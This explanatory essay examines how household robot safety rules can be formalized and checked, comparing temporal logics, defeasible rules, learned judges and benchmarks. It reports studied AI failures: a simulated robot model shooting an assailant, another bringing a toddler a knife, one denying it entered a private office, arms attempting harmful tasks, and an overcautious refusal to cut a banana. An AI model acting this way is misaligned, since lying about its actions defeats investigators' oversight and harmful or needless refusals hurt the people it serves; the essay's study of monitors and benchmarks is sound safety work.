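Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, drew on 338,265 injury reports from about 100 US hospitals in 2023 to find less obvious hazards. In one, a mother who meant to give her ten-year-old daughter a liquid gave her a teaspoon of synthetic dye instead. A language model turned such reports into questions about what someone should or shouldn't do. This method covers far more situations than a few experts could think of, but only injuries that have already happened to people. A robot might cause new kinds of accident, for example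 by holding a dish too hot for any human hand.

An engineer could instead reverse the rule and forbid every combination that nobody has approved:

G(puts_next_to(x, y) → approved(x, y))

This rule prevents the fire on the windowsill as long as nobody has approved putting glass bowls next to curtains. But the robot also can't put down a birthday present, because nobody has approved placing it next to anything. A home gets new objects every week, so the robot would either do very little or ask for approval so often that residents would stop reading the requests.

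### Exceptions and conflicts

The rule G(frying → person_present) requires a cook to stay with the pan even when a child starts climbing out of a window. Adding "∨ emergency" fixes this case, and LTL can express any finite list of exceptions. But the engineer has to define an emergency so that it includes a child at a window and excludes a ringing phone. Exceptions can also have exceptions. If another adult is already holding the child, the cook should stay with the pan.

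Defeasible logic keeps a general rule separate from its exceptions and records which rule wins when they conflict:

- r1: if frying, stay
- r2: if a child is in danger, go to the child
- r3: if another adult is helping the child, stay
- r3 overrides r2, and r2 overrides r1

These three rules give the same result as the LTL formula G(frying → (person_present ∨ (child_in_danger ∧ ¬other_adult_helping))), but the engineer can add r3 without rewriting the other two. This makes defeasible rules easier to maintain, though someone still has to think of each exception.

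Minimum-violation planning works differently. The roboticist Jana Tůmová and colleagues developed it in 2013 for situations in which no plan can satisfy every rule. A program ranks the rules and chooses the plan that breaks the most important ones least. Suppose a robot is watching the pan:

| Plan | Time the child stays in danger | Time the pan is unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the pan | until someone else helps | 0 seconds |
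| Go to the child at once | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Turn off the burner, then go | 7 seconds | 0 seconds |

If the child's safety ranks above the pan, the robot goes to the child at once, because it arrives in 5 seconds instead of 7. This is right if the child is about to fall, but if the child has only trapped a finger in a toy, most people would take two seconds to turn off the burner first.

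Weights allow such tradeoffs. If one second of danger to the child counts as much as w seconds of unattended frying, going at once has a penalty of 5w + 60 and turning off the burner first has a penalty of 7w, so the robot should turn off the burner first if w is below 30. But the engineer has to choose w, and the right value depends on what is happening to the child. Whether the robot chose "the least bad plan" also depends on plans it didn't carry out, so a monitor can't check this from the trace alone.

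Sermanet and colleagues tried to find exceptions automatically for the rules in robot constitutions, which are plain-English lists included in a model's prompt. A language model generates a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, then amends the rule to cover it. This repeats until the model finds no more such situations. For example, a robot forbidden to injure humans might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model adds an exception that lets the robot minimize harm.

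Ten rounds of amendment expanded one constitution of 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to 298,000, roughly the length of a short novel. A model using the longer version agreed with people's answers to ordinary questions 87.7% of the time, up from 85.6%. For Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the same process reduced agreement from 85.1% to 81.5%. Adding exceptions therefore doesn't always bring a rule closer to what people want, and few residents would read such a long document to check them.

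If nobody writes the exceptions down, the robot's behavior depends on which model controls it. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models control of a simulated delivery robot. In one scene the robot came across someone assaulting a worker, and Gemini 4 Neon fired at the assailant in two-thirds of its 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone in any scenario. People also disagree about using force to protect someone, but a household would probably want to settle the question before buying the robot.

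### What a child could reach and what a person knows

CTL's "on some path" operator looks like a natural way to formalize KNIFE, because EF child_has_knife means the child eventually has the knife in some continuation. Another candidate is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what people or machines can bring about. In ATL, ⟨⟨child⟩⟩F child_has_knife means the child has a way to get the knife whatever everyone else does.

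| Situation | EF child_has_knife | ⟨⟨child⟩⟩F child_has_knife | Knife within the child's reach, in the ordinary sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knife is in a locked drawer, and an adult has the key | **true** | false | no |
| The knife is on a low table, and an adult stands ready to grab it | true | **false** | yes |
| The knife is on a low table, and everyone else is in the garden | true | true | yes |

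Neither formula matches KNIFE in all three situations. EF counts the knife as reachable even if the child can get it only when an adult unlocks the drawer and hands it over. ATL assumes that the adult at the table will react in time, which KNIFE is meant not to rely on. A better test models the child acting for, say, 30 seconds while everyone else stands still. If the child can get the knife in this model, knife_reachable is true.

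The model then has to include what the child can climb. A toddler who can reach up to 1 metre can't take a knife from a shelf at 1.4 metres, but can reach 1.45 metres by pushing a 45-centimetre chair to the shelf and standing on it. Children also grow and learn to open latches, so the model needs regular updates.

CPSC's advice to use locks avoids most of this. An engineer can replace KNIFE with

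G(child_home → (knife_locked_away ∨ adult_holding_knife))

Monitoring the new rule requires only a sensor on the drawer and a way to detect who is holding the knife. The rule is stricter than the original because it forbids a magnetic knife rack two metres up the wall, which many parents would consider safe. It also fails if the child has learned to open the lock.

A robot can defeat both versions by bringing the child a knife. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models, which were nearly always safe when they answered written questions about everyday situations. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't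 estimate how often it would happen in a home. A model of what the child can reach should therefore include what the robot might bring.

Some rules concern what people know. A robot passing behind someone with a hot pan should make sure the person knows it is there. Epistemic logic writes this as

G(passing_behind → K_person pan_behind)

where K_person φ means that φ is true in every situation the person can't distinguish from the actual one. A single trace doesn't include those other situations, so ordinary LTL has to use a stand-in such as "warned". The formula G(passing_behind → warned) holds when the robot says "hot pan behind you" to someone wearing headphones.

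The best fix is to require an answer before the robot moves. A person who says "OK" or steps aside has probably understood, though people also say "OK" without listening. Someone who is asleep or hard of hearing may never answer, in which case the robot has to wait or take another route.

### Degrees of risk

Suppose one robot has a 1-in-10,000 chance of scalding someone each time it serves soup, and another has a 1-in-100 chance. In 99 of 100 servings, the second robot's trace looks just like the trace of a safe serving, so no formula about what happened can distinguish the two robots.

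Probabilistic logics such as PCTL can express the requirement. The PCTL formula P<0.001[F burn] means that the probability of an eventual burn is below one in a thousand. A program can check this against a probabilistic model of the robot, or engineers can estimate the probability from many runs.

Estimating very small risks takes many runs. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which would still make 100 mistakes a day. To show with 95% confidence that the mistake rate is below one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 movements without a mistake, or three days of work for this robot. For serious injuries, a household might want a rate below one in 10 million. Showing that would take about 30 million movements without an injury, or more than eight years for one robot.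 A company could finish in three days by using a thousand robots, but the result would apply only to homes similar to those in the test.

The rule "no riskier than necessary" adds a second difficulty because it compares the robot's action with others it could have taken. A property that compares several traces is called a hyperproperty, and LTL cannot refer to a second trace. Könighofer and colleagues designed a shield that makes this kind of comparison, blocking actions that are much riskier than the safest alternative.

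Whether a risk is necessary depends on which alternatives count, and that is hard to decide. Serving soup with a lid on the pot is safer than serving it without one, but leaving it in the kitchen is safer still. If doing nothing always counts as an alternative, the robot can never justify serving soup, but if it doesn't, the robot may carry out a dangerous request in the safest way it can find. Judging necessity therefore requires knowing how much the task is worth, which neither the trace nor the probability of injury shows.

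### How traffic law handles the same problems

Traffic law gives some idea of how far formalization can go, because it has had written rules and court decisions for more than a century. Germany's road traffic regulations begin by requiring constant care and mutual consideration, a rule much like CARE. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The lawmakers had plenty of experience with road accidents and still chose a vague standard, which courts apply after the event.

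Researchers have had more success with specific rules. German drivers must normally stay far enough behind the car in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. This is a rule about ability, like KNIFE, but physics provides a good model of what a car can do. If v is the driver's speed, u the speed of the car in front, t the reaction time, and b and c the two cars' braking rates, the required distance is roughly

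d = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the driver needs one second to react. If both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, d is 30 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 6, d rises to about 49 metres. The legal rule contains none of these numbers, so an engineer has to choose them.

In 2020 Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues formalized German motorway rules, including the rule on safe distances, in metric temporal logic. Their safe-distance formula has an exception for when another car cuts in, which gives the driver behind a few seconds to restore the gap. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues used a defeasible logic to formalize overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, which contain many exceptions.

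Open-ended exceptions remain difficult to formalize, even in traffic law. German law forbids braking hard without a compelling reason. A program can check for some reasons, such as slowing traffic ahead, but it can allow braking for a mattress on the road only if the formula includes mattresses or some broader category.

Specific traffic rules haven't replaced vague ones. A British driver can be guilty of careless driving without breaking a speed limit or any other specific rule. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles for self-driving cars to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. No monitor could check this on a single trip, because it requires comparing risks across many journeys.

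Household rules are harder to formalize than traffic rules because homes have no lane markings or standard signs, and no court publishes decisions on whether a parent standing in the doorway was supervising a child's bath. An engineer can still copy the structure of traffic law by writing formulas for the clear violations and keeping CARE for everything else. Those remaining cases need the kind of judgment a court would make, and for a robot that has to act within seconds, the main candidate for making it is a learned model.

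### The case for a learned judge

Huang, Pan and Ye (2025), in *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning*, argue that fixed rules are too rigid for homes because nobody can list all the hazards. Their example is a robot that follows all its rules while fetching vegetables from the fridge, but doesn't notice a child walking towards a hot stove.

Their system represents a room as a graph, with a node for each person or object and an edge for each pair. A language model first rates how dangerous each pair is, as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a program combines the rating with the distance between the two. A child two metres from a knife would score 1 × ½ = 0.5. The researchers then train a Graphormer, a neural network for graphs, to find the dangerous pairs. When the network finds one, a language model changes the robot's plan, for example by putting the knife away before cooking.

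The network found 91.4% of the dangerous pairs in the test rooms, but only 29.3% of the pairs it flagged were dangerous. For every 100 dangerous pairs, it would catch 91 and raise about 220 false alarms. The labels came partly from a language model's ratings, so the 91.4% measures agreement with those ratings, not how many injuries the system would prevent.

The researchers also compared the network with hand-written LTL rules in simulated kitchens. Both gave warnings to the same kind of language-model planner.

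| Tasks | Hazards handled, LTL rules | Hazards handled, Graphormer | Tasks completed, LTL rules | Tasks completed, Graphormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Intermediate | 80% | 95% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Complex | 40% | 95% | 60% | 92.5% |

These results favor the network over LTL, but they don't test the main argument against LTL, which is that its rules are too rigid. The researchers had written LTL rules for every hazard in the test, and the planner noticed every hazard with both systems. The gap arose when the planner had to respond, possibly because the network's warnings described the danger in plain English. An LTL monitor can do that too, as the Safety Chip does. A fairer test of rigidity would include hazards for which nobody had written a rule.

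Neither approach is clearly faster. The network took about 1.2 seconds to produce a warning, including the time to load it, and a single LTL rule took 0.0002 seconds. Huang, Pan and Ye note that a real home would need thousands of rules. At 0.0002 seconds each, about 6,000 rules would take as long as the network.

A constitution is easier to read than a neural network. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, a robot chef is instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged this as a violation of the constitution, cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first. The check did not require anyone to write a formula for STOVE or define "long" in minutes.

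Across all the tests, the best constitution reached 84.3% agreement with people's answers, the average of 87.7% on ordinary questions and 80.9% when the prompt also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. Without a constitution, the model scored 83.6% on ordinary questions, though it was asked a slightly different question. On questions based on hospital injuries, a six-rule constitution raised the score from 89.7% to 94.7%.

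Written rules still need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model blocked someone from cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg as a violation of a rule protecting living things. The researchers consider the banana case a failure of common sense, but the egg case a moral question on which people disagree.

### Newer tests of learned judges

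AI models look safer on written questions than they are in a physical setting. On ASIMOV-2.0's written scenarios, Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. When the scenarios were videos, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude. In another test, the models had to follow limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" when pointing at objects in an image, and they violated them in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

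Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to identify the last moment in each video at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Its answers differed from the human answers by 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second of them in 56% of videos. That may be accurate enough when a pot is slowly boiling over, but not when a toddler is grabbing a knife.

These models date from 2025, and Google DeepMind has since released newer ones. In July 2026 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when uncertain. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the test without giving scores. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's new model for planning robot tasks did better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people. The new model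 stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and let it resume only when the area was clear.

The latest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 and measures how well a robot resists attempts to trick it into misbehaving. Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The result is impressive, but it applies to hostile users, who aren't involved in most household accidents.

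Models can also carry out undisguised dangerous requests. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlled real robot arms and received five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. According to *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026), one task involved mixing bleach with another chemical.

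### Guarantees and audits

Defenders of formal rules object more to learned judges' lack of any guarantee than to their average accuracy. Zhan and colleagues accept that a model's judgment is useful for preliminary screening, but argue that it can't replace a precise definition of safety. A monitor for MICROWAVE gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, and anyone can check that verdict by hand. A learned judge may give a different answer after a software update or a small change in the prompt.

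A formula also helps investigators after an accident, because they can check separately whether the rule was wrong, a sensor failed or the robot ignored the monitor. A learned judge can give reasons for its verdict, but they may be false. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. Investigators should therefore rely on sensor records rather than the robot's account.

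Passing a safety test doesn't show that a robot is safe in a particular home. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark necessary but insufficient. The benchmark measures how a model behaves under test conditions, but doesn't certify the whole robot or determine what it may do at a specific site. A benchmark can't establish, for example, whether a robot may enter a particular bathroom while a child is in the tub.

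The objection is weaker for the rules in this section. A monitor for CARE guarantees only that the robot is slow and the lid is on. If those conditions describe carefulness poorly, guaranteeing them is of little use. A learned judge that detects 90% of careless movements could prevent more burns than a perfectly reliable monitor of the wrong formula.

### Combining formulas with a judge

Several designs use both. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks instructions against a constitution before they reach the robot's body, though they haven't built the complete system. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, with three gates that share one safety policy with the planner. Sharing a policy keeps the planner and gates consistent, but if the policy omits a hazard, they may all miss it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly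 advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, since each has holes but a stack of them blocks most hazards.

For an engineer adding a judge to a set of monitors, the main choice is whether the judge can override a formula.

| Situation | The judge can only add restrictions | The judge can also grant exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to put a glass bowl next to a sunny curtain | The judge can block it | The judge can block it |
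| A child is climbing out of a window while the robot watches a frying pan | The robot has to stay with the pan | The judge can let it go |
| The judge makes a mistake | The robot may refuse a harmless task, but the formulas still hold | The robot may break a formula |
| Someone tricks the judge | The formulas still hold | The robot may break a formula |

A judge that can only add restrictions preserves the guarantee, because the robot acts only when both the monitor and the judge allow it. Such a judge helps with unlisted hazards and vague standards but not with exceptions. It can also make the robot much less useful, as happened in the RoboSafe tests with the model that judged each action.

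An engineer can decide for each rule whether the judge can override it. The frying rule needs exceptions because leaving the pan is sometimes right. MICROWAVE and BLEACH don't, since no ordinary emergency requires running a microwave with a fork inside or mixing bleach with ammonia. If the judge can't override those two, enforcing them no longer depends on whether a model refuses a dangerous request, though it still depends on detecting the fork and knowing what is in the bottles.
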